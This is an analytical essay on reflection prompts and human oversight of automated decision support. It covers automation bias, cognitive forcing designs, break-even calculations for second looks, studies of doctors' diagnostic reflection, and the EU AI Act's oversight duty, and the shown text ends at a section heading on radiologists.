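# Reflection prompts in human oversight of automated systems: when a second look improves judgement and when it only adds work

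## What reflection prompts are and what they are meant to fix

A reflection prompt is a request, question, delay or required step meant to make a person think again before a decision becomes final. Designers add these prompts to systems in which a person checks a machine's output, such as a reading of a medical image, a ranking of job applicants or a fraud alert on a payment. The reviewer is the person who checks the output and accepts or overrides it. The usual name for this arrangement is "human in the loop", meaning that the output takes effect only after a person has had the chance to stop or change it.

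Suppose a doctor in an emergency department is reading an X-ray of a patient's spine. On her own, she would notice a faint line in one vertebra and call it a fracture. But the hospital's software has already labelled the image "no fracture". She reads the label first, agrees, and sends the patient home. When the error is discovered, a designer proposes adding a box that opens after every reading and displays the question "Are you sure?"

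The box may lead the doctor to go back to the image, see the line and change her answer. Going back to a case after an initial judgement is a second look, whether or not a prompt led to it. A change from a wrong initial judgement to a right final one is a correction. But the box also opens on all the cases she had already read correctly. On most of those it will take her a few seconds and change nothing. On some it may make her doubt a correct reading and replace it with a wrong one, which is a reversal.

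Whether the box is worth having therefore depends on whether the judgement under review was wrong, whether this reviewer can find the error, and how much work the second look adds. The example favours the box, because the doctor can see the fracture and would have seen it without the software. A trainee who cannot tell that line from a normal shadow would not find the error on a second look, though the judgement is just as wrong. And if only one reading in a thousand is wrong, the box opens 999 times for no benefit for each time it could help.

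### Forms of prompt

"Are you sure?" is a confirmation, the cheapest kind of prompt to build and the easiest to dismiss. The same designer could have chosen among several others:

- a delay, in which the "accept" button stays inactive for ten seconds after the image opens;
- a commit-first step, in which the doctor enters her own reading before the software's label appears;
- a request for reasons, in which she writes down what in the image supports her answer and what speaks against it;
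- a checklist, in which she ticks off each vertebra as she inspects it.

Some of these prompts are also cognitive forcing functions, designs that make a person reason about a case at the moment of decision. The commit-first step is the clearest example, because the doctor must give her own answer before she can continue. Experiments have found that such designs can reduce the acceptance of wrong AI advice. A confirmation hardly qualifies, because she can satisfy it with one click. A delay gives her time to think but no particular reason to use it. A request for reasons may or may not qualify, depending on whether she can close the box by typing "looks normal".

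Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025) point out in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that even with a commit-first step, the doctor's analysis and the software's remain separate, so once the label appears she still has to guess what might have produced it. They describe two kinds of system that give no recommendation. A "reflection machine" asks the decision-maker questions generated from the data and her own analysis. "Evaluative AI" sets out evidence for and against several hypotheses and leaves the choice to her. Fischer and Schraffenberger (2025), in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?*, mention a prototype for almost exactly the doctor's task, which offers one explanation for the presence of a spinal fracture and another for its absence. Holmberg and colleagues make a design argument for trying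 such systems but report no experiment, so their paper doesn't show how well the systems work.

### Automation bias, complacency and reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated suggestions over contrary information. The doctor showed it if she saw the faint line but discounted it because the label contradicted it. Complacency is a failure to monitor, usually by someone who has found the system reliable. It is the better word if the software had been right all week and she barely glanced at the image. The two overlap, and researchers do not always distinguish them. The difference matters somewhat to a designer, because a complacent reviewer may only need to look, whereas a biased one has already looked and needs a reason to weigh the evidence differently.

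Both words describe tendencies, whereas over-reliance and under-reliance describe what happens in a given case. Over-reliance is accepting a machine's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. One accepted error does not prove a bias, since the reviewer might have made the same mistake alone. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, make this point about legal proof. A court usually has only one decision or a handful to examine, while showing a psychological bias normally takes many data points and a known right answer. In hiring or in a court case, people may disagree about what the right answer is.

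The evidence is mixed, and the causes are varied. Laux and Ruschemeier list the reviewer's tiredness, conscientiousness, training and accountability for the result, as well as the screen layout, workload, task complexity and social setting. A prompt changes only one or two of these.

A prompt can also overcorrect. Reviewers who are constantly told that the machine may be wrong can start to discount it when it is right, and Laux and Ruschemeier warn that this could become a systematic bias of its own. The extra errors harm the organisation that runs the system and may also harm the people whose cases it decides. To show that a prompt works, evaluators therefore need to measure both whether over-reliance fell and how many correct outputs reviewers rejected.

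### From control rooms to clinics

The concern is much older than AI advice. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) covers process industries, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge begins with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

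People are bad at this kind of monitoring. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Taking over is also hard. Manual skill fades without practice, and so does the knowledge an operator needs to devise a strategy for an unusual fault, because that knowledge grows only through use and feedback. An operator who has to step in at a moment's notice also has no time to learn the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before taking over to get a feel for the process.

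One of Bainbridge's examples is effectively a reflection prompt. The classic way to keep operators attentive to a steady process was to make them keep a log of readings, but she commented that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". An operator can therefore follow the rule fully without thinking about the plant. She also did not favour making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, since they would then stop trusting it.

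Bainbridge's most serious objection is that the operator cannot fully check the computer's decisions. Companies install a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so no operator can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is a poor standard for that check, and Bainbridge called the monitor's task impossible. Asking reviewers to try harder does not settle whether they can find the error.

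Bainbridge based her argument on other people's studies rather than her own experiment, and parts of it apply to today's reviewers better than others. The half-hour limit comes from studies of displays on which almost nothing changes. A doctor who opens a new image every few minutes has more to hold her attention, though serious errors may be just as rare in her work.

Medical researchers have addressed the problem in experts working without a machine. Croskerry (2003), in *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking*, argued that errors of thinking underlie most diagnostic errors in emergency departments, and that doctors can prevent many of them through metacognition, or thinking about their own thinking. He proposed that doctors learn forcing strategies at three levels, universal, generic and specific, with the specific ones aimed at known pitfalls of clinical reasoning. For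 the doctor with the X-ray, a specific strategy might be a rule to keep looking for a second fracture after finding one.

Ten years later Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013), in *Cognitive debiasing 2*, ranked such rules by how forceful they are. At the strong end, a hospital removes concentrated potassium solution from its wards so that nobody there can give it by mistake. Explicit "if this, then this" rules are weaker, and encouragement is the weakest. A cognitive forcing function in their sense depends on the clinician consciously applying it, so the person about to err has to remember the rule. Designers of AI interfaces have kept the name but built the rule into the software. The reviewer can no longer forget the step, but she can still complete it without paying attention, as Bainbridge's operators did with their logs.

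The case for forcing strategies in medicine rested partly on hope. The 2013 review calls debiasing "an inexact science" and says that most studies of these methods took place outside clinical practice.

### Fast and slow thinking

Most reflection prompts rest on the dual-process account in psychology, which distinguishes fast thinking (also called Type 1 or System 1) from slow thinking (Type 2 or System 2). Fast thinking is automatic, takes little effort and works largely by recognising patterns, while slow thinking is deliberate and proceeds step by step. The prompt is meant to start slow thinking. On this account, roughly, the label and a mostly normal image led the doctor to a quick, wrong answer that felt complete, so slow thinking never started.

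According to Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, the doctor must then detect that her first response needs overriding, begin to reason analytically, restructure the problem and find an alternative. A general prompt such as "Are you sure?" helps mainly with the first step, and the doctor has to do the rest. She can fail at the rest even when she knows that bias is possible, because she may not know in which direction or how strongly it is skewing her judgement, or may remain convinced she was right.

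A weak point in this account is that slow thinking cannot supply knowledge a person lacks. Someone who added a column of figures too quickly can find the slip by adding it again, but someone who never learned the Finnish word for "horse" will not arrive at it by concentrating. The doctor's error is of the first kind and the trainee's is of the second, though they look the same from outside. Croskerry and his colleagues grant part of this when they write that successfully overriding an intuition depends on prior knowledge and experience as well as on a disposition to think things over.

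According to the same review, fast thinking handles the vast majority of daily decisions and generally serves people well. A prompt to reconsider every quick answer will therefore mostly interrupt good ones. How much diagnostic error comes from fast thinking is disputed. Much teaching in emergency medicine presents slow thinking as a check on the biases of fast thinking. Critics argue that the two normally work together, and they put more weight on gaps in knowledge as a cause of error. If the critics are right, teaching or better information would correct many errors that a prompt would not.

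### Cognitive load and engagement

Cognitive load is the demand that a task makes on limited attention and working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. A reflection prompt adds to this load because a doctor, for example, has to read the question, recall the case and weigh it again, perhaps with the next patient already waiting. Bainbridge reports a study by Ephrath in which a control system performed worse with computer aid than without, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

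Busy reviewers may often lean on the machine, but they can also do the reverse. Bainbridge quotes an observation that operators let the computer do most of the assigning under light loads and overrode it much more often under heavy loads. A designer therefore cannot assume that a busy reviewer relies too much on the machine.

Engagement generally means how much attention and effort a reviewer gives a case. Researchers and managers use the word in three senses, and advice that fits one sense can be wrong for another.

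Engagement can be a lasting trait, meaning a person's general inclination to think hard. This includes conscientiousness and Need for Cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Engagement can also be a passing state, meaning how absorbed or tired the person is at the time. A conscientious doctor can be exhausted at four in the morning. Finally, it can be observed work, meaning what the doctor did on the case, such as whether she enlarged the image, how long she spent on it and which findings she recorded.

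Fischer and Schraffenberger complain that evaluations of decision-support systems look almost entirely at the final decision and neglect the thinking that led to it. Brain recordings and pupil measurements can track mental effort, but they require equipment and expertise, so the two researchers propose a questionnaire. Their draft items ask, for instance, whether the system helped the person compare options or evaluate a recommendation. They have not yet validated the scale, and a reviewer may sincerely report more reflection than she did. They also suggest that decision-makers could use the questionnaire as a checklist while they work, which would make it a reflection prompt too.

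Observed work can also be misleading. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine the time stamps of oversight decisions for signs of poor attention. A decision made two seconds after a forty-page file was opened is good evidence that nobody read the file, but a two-minute gap is much weaker evidence that somebody thought about it. A fast decision can also be right, since an experienced radiologist may need only a few seconds. Fischer and Schraffenberger borrow a distinction from education research between deep engagement, which is active and intentional, and shallow engagement, which is mechanical, like learning a text by rote. The plant operators' logs recorded plenty of work, but all of it may have been shallow.

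### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

The AI Act's provision on human oversight, published on the European Commission's website as *Article 14*, requires providers, the companies that build high-risk systems, to supply them in a way that lets overseers "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely or over-rely on a system's output. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse that output. For remote biometric identification, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that automation bias is the only psychological bias in the Act, and that the duty is to make overseers aware of it, not to reduce it. A provider could therefore conclude that a warning in the manual is enough. Laux and Ruschemeier argue for a stricter reading,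 under which the measures must make the bias less likely, and add that many of its causes, including workload, are controlled by the organisation that uses the system. The article's wording has not changed since the Act was adopted, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 changed its starting date. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 in areas such as recruitment, credit and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which would probably include the doctor's X-ray software. These dates apply even if the technical standards meant to set out the duties in detail are not ready.

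## Estimating whether a second look will help

A second look raises accuracy when it produces more corrections than reversals. Designers can estimate whether it will do so from three rates:

- the initial error rate, e, which is the share of judgements that are wrong before the second look;
- the correction rate, c, which is the share of those wrong judgements that the reviewer changes to right ones;
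- the reversal rate, b, which is the share of right judgements that she changes to wrong ones.

The second look adds e·c to the share of right judgements and takes away (1 − e)·b, so:

gain in accuracy = e·c − (1 − e)·b

If the reviewer leaves a judgement alone, or swaps one wrong answer for another, she spends time but does not affect the gain.

Suppose the doctors in the emergency department correct 20% of their wrong readings when the "Are you sure?" box opens, and spoil 2% of their right ones. That sounds like a good prompt, since they are ten times as likely to fix a wrong reading as to spoil a right one. But the result for every 1,000 readings depends on how many were wrong to begin with:

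| Initial error rate | Wrong readings at the start | Corrections | Reversals | Net change in right readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 10 | 19 | −9 |
| 9% | 90 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 16 | +24 |

At an error rate of 5% there are 19 right readings for every wrong one, so even a low reversal rate does more damage than the corrections can make up for. Corrections and reversals cancel out at the break-even error rate, which comes from setting the gain to zero:

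break-even error rate = b / (b + c)

Here the break-even error rate is 2 / (2 + 20), or about 9%. Below that rate, the box makes the doctors less accurate. A prompt can therefore start out useful and become harmful. If the hospital buys better software and the doctors' error rate falls from 20% to 5%, the box goes from adding 24 correct readings per 1,000 to removing 9, even if the doctors respond to it as before.

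In the formula, e is the error rate of the judgement under review, which here is the doctor's reading after she has seen the label. It is easy to use the software's error rate by mistake. Suppose the software mislabels 100 images in 1,000. Without any prompt, the doctor notices half of those mistakes and wrongly rejects 9 of the 900 correct labels, so her error rate is 5.9%. A designer who used the software's 10% would expect the box to add 2 correct readings per 1,000, but it would remove 7.

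### Reviewing time and unequal harms

If each second look takes 30 seconds, 1,000 of them take eight hours and twenty minutes. At an initial error rate of 20%, the hospital gets 24 extra correct readings, each taking about 21 minutes of second looks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what else the doctors would have done with the time and how much harm a wrong reading does.

The two kinds of change may also differ in importance. Let V be the harm that a correction avoids, H the harm that a reversal causes, and k the cost of one second look, all in the same units. The prompt is worth having when e·c·V is larger than (1 − e)·b·H + k, which gives a new break-even point:

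break-even error rate = (b·H + k) / (b·H + c·V)

The first adjustment is for the doctor's time, with both harms set at 1. If the hospital would spend an hour of a doctor's time to prevent one wrong reading, a 30-second look counts as 1/120 of a wrong reading. This raises the break-even error rate from 9% to about 13%.

Unequal harms can move the break-even error rate much further. Suppose that missing a fracture does five times as much harm as a false alarm, and ignore the time a second look takes. If the doctor reads an image as "no fracture", a correction finds a missed fracture and a reversal raises a false alarm, so the break-even error rate drops to about 2%. If she reads it as "fracture", a correction removes a false alarm and a reversal creates a missed fracture, so the break-even rate is 33%. If c and b are the same for both kinds of reading, the hospital may do best to open the box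 only after "no fracture". The ratio of five is a value judgement that measurement can't settle, so the people who run the system have to make it openly.

### Rates from second looks without AI

Researchers have studied second looks in medicine for years without any machine involved, and a few of their studies contain enough detail to estimate c and b.

Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2015), in *Reflecting on Diagnostic Errors*, came close to testing the "Are you sure?" box. They asked 47 residents (doctors in specialist training) to diagnose 16 written cases quickly, then to reconsider every diagnosis and keep or change it, without telling them how. The residents spent an average of 97 seconds reading each case the first time and 17 seconds on the second look. They changed only 60 of 745 diagnoses. Their mean score rose from 1.20 to 1.22 out of 2, and the number of fully correct diagnoses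 rose from 309 to 322.

That increase of 13 was the net result of correcting 16 of the 436 diagnoses that had started out wrong or only partly right (c was about 3.7%) and reversing 3 of the 309 that had started out right (b was about 1%). The break-even error rate was therefore about 21%, far below the residents' actual error rate of 59%, so the second look improved accuracy. The 745 second looks took about three and a half hours in total, or 16 minutes for each extra correct diagnosis.

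Anyone taking a correction rate from this paper should use its results rather than the sentence in its discussion where Monteiro and colleagues write that residents "revised correctly" 18% of the wrong diagnoses. The residents revised 28 of 158 completely wrong diagnoses, which is 18%, but the new answers scored an average of only 0.50 out of 2, so at most seven of the 28 can have become fully correct. A designer who took 18% as the correction rate would expect almost five times as many corrections as the residents made.

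The reversal rate is also uncertain because it is based on only three cases. The break-even error rate would have been 8% with one reversal and 35% with six.

Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, asked for far more work and found no gain. They gave 186 medical students in Dublin four written cases. A control group wrote down the first diagnosis that came to mind. The other students also gave a first diagnosis, but then listed the evidence for and against it, named alternatives (two in one group, six in another), weighed those in the same way and chose a final answer.

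The students who reflected changed 70 diagnoses, making 30 corrections and 40 reversals. Those asked for two alternatives made 16 corrections and 26 reversals, and those asked for six made 14 of each. This difference could easily be due to chance. Asking for six alternatives did not make the final diagnoses more accurate than asking for two. But the comparison is weaker than it seems, because students asked for six came up with only three on average, and both groups had the same amount of time.

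The counts give a rough estimate of the two rates. The 70 changes were 17% of the cases, so there were about 412 cases. First impressions were right about 47% of the time, so roughly 194 diagnoses started out right and 218 wrong. That makes c about 14% and b about 21%, with a break-even error rate of about 60%, somewhat above the students' error rate of 53%. The students corrected errors at nearly four times the rate of the residents in Hamilton, but changed right answers to wrong ones at about twenty times the residents' rate.

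These estimates are approximate because the counts and the reported mean scores do not match exactly. A net loss of 10 correct diagnoses in 412 would lower accuracy by about 2.4 percentage points, but the mean scores fell by 7 points in the two-alternative group and by 4 points in the six-alternative group, even though the six-alternative group made as many corrections as reversals. The counts also do not allow for changes from one wrong diagnosis to another, which some students presumably made. Neither the counts nor the scores show a benefit. They do not prove harm either, because the differences in final accuracy among the three groups could be due to chance.

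The evidence from examinations is more favourable. Graber, Hess and colleagues (2012), in a conference abstract, analysed the keystrokes of 500 residents taking the American certification examination in internal medicine. The residents changed their answers on 12% of the 80 diagnosis questions, and changes from wrong to right were almost twice as common as changes from right to wrong. This advantage did not hold for low-ability residents answering complex questions. Most studies have found that changing answers helps, according to *Pathology program directors beliefs on changing answers and literature review*. Many candidates still believe that they should stick with their first answer.

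A ratio of two to one shows that these residents gained from changing their answers, but it does not show what would happen elsewhere. If their first answers had been wrong 30% of the time, c would have been nearly five times b, and the break-even error rate would have been about 18%. If the same residents responded in the same way on a ward where 5% of diagnoses were wrong, they would make about four reversals for every correction.

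The gain per question can also be very small. In *Investigation of answer changes on the USMLE® Step 2 Clinical Knowledge examination*, Ouyang, Harik and colleagues (2019) studied 27,830 people taking one of the tests required for a medical licence in the United States. In a one-hour block of about 44 questions, the average candidate returned to 16 and changed 1.4 answers, with 0.59 going from wrong to right and 0.40 from right to wrong. That raised the score by about 0.4 percentage points. A candidate who has finished early loses nothing by reviewing answers, but a doctor with patients waiting loses time needed to treat them.

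### Haste or missing knowledge

The dispute over whether diagnostic errors come mainly from haste or from missing knowledge is largely about c, which should be high for hasty mistakes and low for mistakes made from not knowing the disease.

Investigators tend to attribute past errors to haste and other faults of reasoning. Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, cite research that found faulty reasoning in about 75% of the diagnostic errors investigated in American academic hospitals. But investigators usually know before they start that the diagnosis was wrong, and *A Safety-II approach to learn from practice variation in the diagnostic process* warns that such reviews are prone to hindsight bias. They can easily describe a quick decision as careless when it would have looked efficient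 had it turned out right.

Experiments that mislead doctors on purpose give better evidence. In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy*, Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2010) tested whether a structured re-examination of the case findings would counteract availability bias in residents. Availability bias is the tendency to favour a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind, for instance after a recent similar case. The re-examination did counteract it, according to the summary by Hartigan, Brooks and colleagues (2020) in *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*.

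Another experiment comes closer to the problem of a misleading software label. The recent scoping review *From Classroom to Clinic* reports that 79 residents diagnosed written cases that came with the referring doctor's suggested diagnosis. Reflection reduced their acceptance of misleading suggestions from 25.9% to 17.6%. Residents who reflected were also more accurate when the suggestion was right (62.0% against 49.1%), so they had not simply become suspicious of every suggestion.

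Telling doctors to slow down has done little by itself to improve their accuracy. Hartigan and colleagues describe several experiments in which doctors or trainees who worked more slowly, or were told to, were no more accurate. They also note that reflection has helped residents and practising doctors but not students, and suggest that it may only work for people with enough background knowledge. Monteiro and colleagues favour the same explanation for their residents' low correction rate. They cite a study in which psychology students got 66% of general knowledge questions right when they answered at once, but only 4% when they put off the question and revised their answer.

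Results from the licensing examination support this view on a much larger scale. When candidates with high overall scores changed a wrong answer, they reached the right one about 66% of the time, compared with about 50% for candidates who failed. The failing candidates also changed as many right answers to wrong ones per block as the strong candidates did, although they must have had fewer right answers to begin with. Lack of time may explain some of their difficulty, since they returned to only 12 questions per block, while strong candidates returned to 18. But it does not easily explain why they so often replaced one wrong answer with another.

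Knowledge may also protect doctors from being misled in the first place. In *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, 62 residents saw a set of cases intended to bias them, then diagnosed four similar-looking cases of other diseases. Residents who knew more about the features that distinguish the diseases gave an average of 0.35 biased diagnoses, and those who knew less gave 0.97. The researchers could randomly assign only the biasing cases, so residents with more knowledge may have differed in other ways too.

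The results from the Dublin students complicate the simplest version of the knowledge argument. In the group that had to list two alternatives, students included the right diagnosis among their answers in 70% of cases, but made it their final choice in only 42%. They could often name the disease, but they seem to have lacked the ability to tell which of their candidates fitted the patient best. That ability is also a kind of knowledge, but a test of disease names would not measure it.

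The two sides are partly studying different errors. In the experiments on misleading cues, many residents knew enough to answer correctly but failed to use that knowledge, so c could be high. In the experiments with hard cases and no planted cue, many participants never knew the answer. Over-reliance on a machine can be either kind of error. The doctor with the X-ray resembles a resident misled by a referral letter, so her correction rate may be high, while the trainee's is probably close to zero.

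### Difficulty and the choice of cases

Difficulty affects all three rates. Very easy cases produce few errors to correct, while very hard ones produce many that the reviewer cannot find. A second look should therefore help most on cases of intermediate difficulty, which the reviewer sometimes gets wrong but is able to get right.

Costa Filho and colleagues found some support for this. They showed 12 photographs of skin conditions to 61 final-year students in Brazil, who had 30 seconds to make an initial diagnosis of each. For the next three and a half minutes, one group listed evidence for and against that diagnosis and two alternatives, while the other group did a crossword. Accuracy rose from 46.0% to 49.7% in the reflection group and fell from 40.5% to 38.4% in the crossword group. On the six easier images, the reflection group got 76.8% right in the end, compared with 60.1% for the crossword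 group. On the six harder ones, the figures were 22.7% and 16.7%, a difference that chance could explain.

The reflection group started 5.5 points ahead, so part of its lead on the easier images probably existed before anyone reflected. The researchers also assigned whole groups of students in turn rather than individuals at random. The more cautious measure is the difference between the groups' changes, which is 5.9 points. At three and a half minutes per image, that comes to about an hour of reflection for each extra correct diagnosis, nearly four times as long as the residents needed with their 17-second looks.

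These results are in some tension with the common claim, which Lambe and colleagues repeat, that reflection helps most on complex cases. The two may be compatible if "complex" means a case with many findings to put together and "difficult" means one that most people get wrong. A knowledgeable resident might need time to assemble the findings of a complex case, but more time would not help a student diagnose a rare skin disease they have never seen.

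Who chooses the cases for a second look also matters. Examination candidates choose for themselves, and many probably return to questions they had marked as doubtful. They therefore recheck answers with a high error rate and leave most of their secure right answers alone. The Dublin students had to work through the full procedure on every case, including those they had got right, and think of reasons against each first diagnosis. That may be why their reversal rate was so high, although their inexperience is an equally good explanation.

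Monteiro and colleagues asked residents to reconsider all their diagnoses and let them decide which to change. The residents chose fairly well. The diagnoses they revised had an average initial score of 0.64 out of 2, compared with 1.25 for those they kept. But they doubted far too few of their weak answers, and of the 436 diagnoses that were not fully right at first, 420 were still not fully right at the end.

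Other doctors seem to have the same problem. Meyer (2012), in *The Relationship Between Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Utilization*, reported preliminary results from 50 physicians whose average confidence in their diagnoses was 70.5% and whose average accuracy was 22.8%. A prompt may not easily improve this self-knowledge. In *Consider the opposite debiasing to improve self assessment* (2025), anaesthesia residents rated their own skills before and after an exercise in considering the opposite. The accuracy of their technical ratings hardly changed. Their communication and leadership ratings became more accurate, but by too little to meet the researchers' own standard for a meaningful effect. The experiment tested ratings of general skills, so it is only indirect evidence about doubts over a particular case. If reviewers' own doubts miss most errors, something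 else has to help choose which cases get a second look, such as a record of errors on earlier cases.

### Measuring the rates locally

A designer cannot assume that e, c and b from a published study will hold elsewhere. The initial error rate is the clearest example. In both the Dublin and the Hamilton experiments, more than half of the first diagnoses were wrong or only partly right, because the researchers chose cases hard enough to leave room for improvement. In practice, between 5% and 15% of diagnoses are wrong, according to the studies cited in *A Safety-II approach*. Warrick (2012), in *Diagnostic Accuracy in Children Presenting with an Acute Illness in a District Hospital Setting*, compared the admission and discharge diagnoses of 378 children at a London hospital and found errors in 19 cases (5%). This comparison misses errors that nobody discovered, so the true rate may have been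 higher.

At the Hamilton residents' correction and reversal rates, a second look at 1,000 diagnoses with an initial error rate of 5% would produce about 2 corrections and 9 reversals. With an initial error rate of 15%, it would produce between 5 and 6 corrections and about 8 reversals. A second look that helped in the experiment would therefore do net harm across the whole normal range of error rates. These figures are not a forecast, because the correction and reversal rates would change too. Doctors may hold on to right answers more firmly when the cases are familiar, which would lower the reversal rate, and the errors that remain in routine work may be unusually hard to see, which would lower the correction rate.

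A hospital can start measuring e by following up its own cases. The tool in *A Novel Tool for Diagnostic Reflection and Calibration* lets residents record a diagnosis and their confidence in it, then later compare it with the outcome. The diagnosis later changed in a major way in 6.5% of high-confidence cases and did not change at all in 35% of low-confidence cases. A changed diagnosis does not always mean the first was wrong, since an illness can develop. But the figures suggest that an average error rate can hide large differences between kinds of case.

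To estimate c and b, the hospital needs the reviewer's answers before and after the second look, and a reliable correct answer, for each case in a sample. Final answers alone are not enough, because a prompt that causes 20 corrections and 20 reversals leaves the total number of correct answers unchanged. The reviewers must also be the people who will use the system, working at roughly their normal pace.

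Averages over all reviewers can also mislead. Imagine a department where experienced doctors have an initial error rate of 4%, correct 30% of their errors and spoil 1% of their right answers. Trainees have an error rate of 15%, correct 10% of their errors and spoil 5% of their right answers. The prompt would leave the trainees with about 28 fewer right answers per 1,000 and the experienced doctors with about 2 more, even though the trainees seem the natural group to prompt because they make far more mistakes.

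Chance can greatly affect estimates from small samples. If 5% of decisions are wrong and the true correction rate is 20%, a sample of 1,000 decisions contains about 50 errors and the reviewers will correct about 10. They could easily correct 5 or 15 instead, which would put the estimate of c at 10% or 30%. With a reversal rate of 2%, the estimated break-even error rate could then be anything from 6% to 17%.

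## Choosing whether the person or the machine answers first

With a commit-first step, the doctor with the X-ray would have recorded her own reading before she saw the software's label. The reason for this order is anchoring, the tendency of a person's final judgement to stay close to the first answer they consider. Committing first keeps the label from becoming the anchor, but mostly by putting her own reading in its place, and she may hold on to that reading even when the label is right.

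### Five possible orders

- **Machine first.** The image and the label appear together, and the doctor accepts or rejects the label. This asks the least of her and can be very quick, but the label is in view while she looks.
- **Person first, then update.** This is the commit-first step, with a chance to change the answer once the label appears. She does the full work of an unaided reading on every case, plus a comparison at the end.
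- **Machine on request.** The image appears with a button that reveals the label. She can work the case out alone or click at once, so the effort and the anchor depend on her habits.
- **Machine after a delay.** The label appears after, say, 30 seconds. The time cost is fixed, whether or not she uses the wait to form her own view.
- **Independent answers.** She and the software read the image separately. If they agree, the answer stands, and if they disagree, a second doctor decides. The label cannot anchor her because she never sees it, but the hospital has to pay for the second reader.

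Updating also supplies the before-and-after answers needed to count corrections and reversals. If the machine answers first, there is no initial human answer to compare. Researchers call the updating sequence a judge-advisor system. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses it, and also makes participants pick out the features the AI has highlighted, to check that they read the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when person and machine agree from the start, nobody can tell from these answers whether the person relied on the machine.

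For numerical judgements, the same record gives a measure of anchoring called the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves towards the machine's figure divided by the distance between their first figure and the machine's. An expert who starts at 20, sees the machine's 40 and settles on 30 has a weight of 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on computational pathology, found an average weight of 0.51, so the experts ended up about halfway between their own assessment and the machine's. They moved further towards the machine's figure under time pressure.

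### Forcing designs against explanations

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) borrowed cognitive forcing functions from medicine and applied them to AI advice. They analysed data from 199 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose, from about ten options, the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. They then picked a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour.

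The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its mistakes. It found the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in 75% of the meals. In the others, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing the next highest, which contained few carbohydrates.

Some participants worked without AI. Two designs showed the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation that included the estimated carbohydrate reduction and similarity in flavour. One of these also showed the AI's confidence when it was low. The three forcing designs gave the same suggestion and explanation, one on request, one after the participant had answered, and one after a 30-second wait. Each participant answered two blocks of questions, each with a different design.

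| | No AI | Explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient, AI right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Reported difficulty (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Reported complexity (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of right answers and cut over-reliance by 16 points. Over all cases it made no measurable difference, because it also seems to have lowered accuracy by about five points where the AI was right. This estimate comes from the calculated row. With explanations, people answered 56% of all cases correctly. The AI was wrong in a quarter of the cases, and people got 8% of those right, which accounts for 2 of the 56 points. The other 54 points came from the three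 quarters of cases where the AI was right, so people got 72% of those right. The same calculation for the forcing designs gives 67%. Rounding in the published figures alone could put the drop anywhere from 3 to 7 points, and chance could account for all of it.

If forcing raised accuracy by 19 points where the AI is wrong and lowered it by 5 where it is right, whatever the AI's overall accuracy, the two effects would cancel out with an AI that is right 79% of the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, forcing would lower total accuracy by between two and three points. As with the "Are you sure?" box, a hospital that installs a forcing design and later buys better software could end up with less accurate decisions than it would have without forcing.

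Forcing also failed to prevent much of the harm from wrong AI suggestions. In the cases where the AI was wrong, people working without it found the right ingredient 49% of the time, so even the forced participants did far worse than they would have without its suggestion. The well-known fall in over-reliance applies only to the choice of which ingredient to remove. For the complete answer, including the replacement, over-reliance fell from 30% to 26%, which could be chance.

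The experiment cannot show which order is best, because the three forcing designs did not differ measurably from one another. Average reported difficulty did not rise with forcing, but participants found the forcing designs more complex. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, though these differences could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, participants did best with the designs they trusted and liked least. Buçinca and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between effectiveness and acceptability. But better performance may have caused some of the low ratings, because a participant who has just caught the AI in several mistakes has a good reason to trust it less.

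Most of the benefit went to people who enjoy effortful thinking. The researchers also excluded 49 of the 260 people they recruited for repeatedly choosing ingredients that were not on the plate. An employer cannot exclude its most careless reviewers from its results.

A later experiment by Agudo and colleagues isolated the effect of answer order. According to *Judge first, then ask*, a summary for people who use AI at work, the 150 participants also worked with a simulated AI. Those who judged first were nearly twice as likely to be right when the AI was wrong, while those who saw its advice first did better when it was right. The meal experiment showed the same tradeoff.

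### Radiologists who answer before the AI

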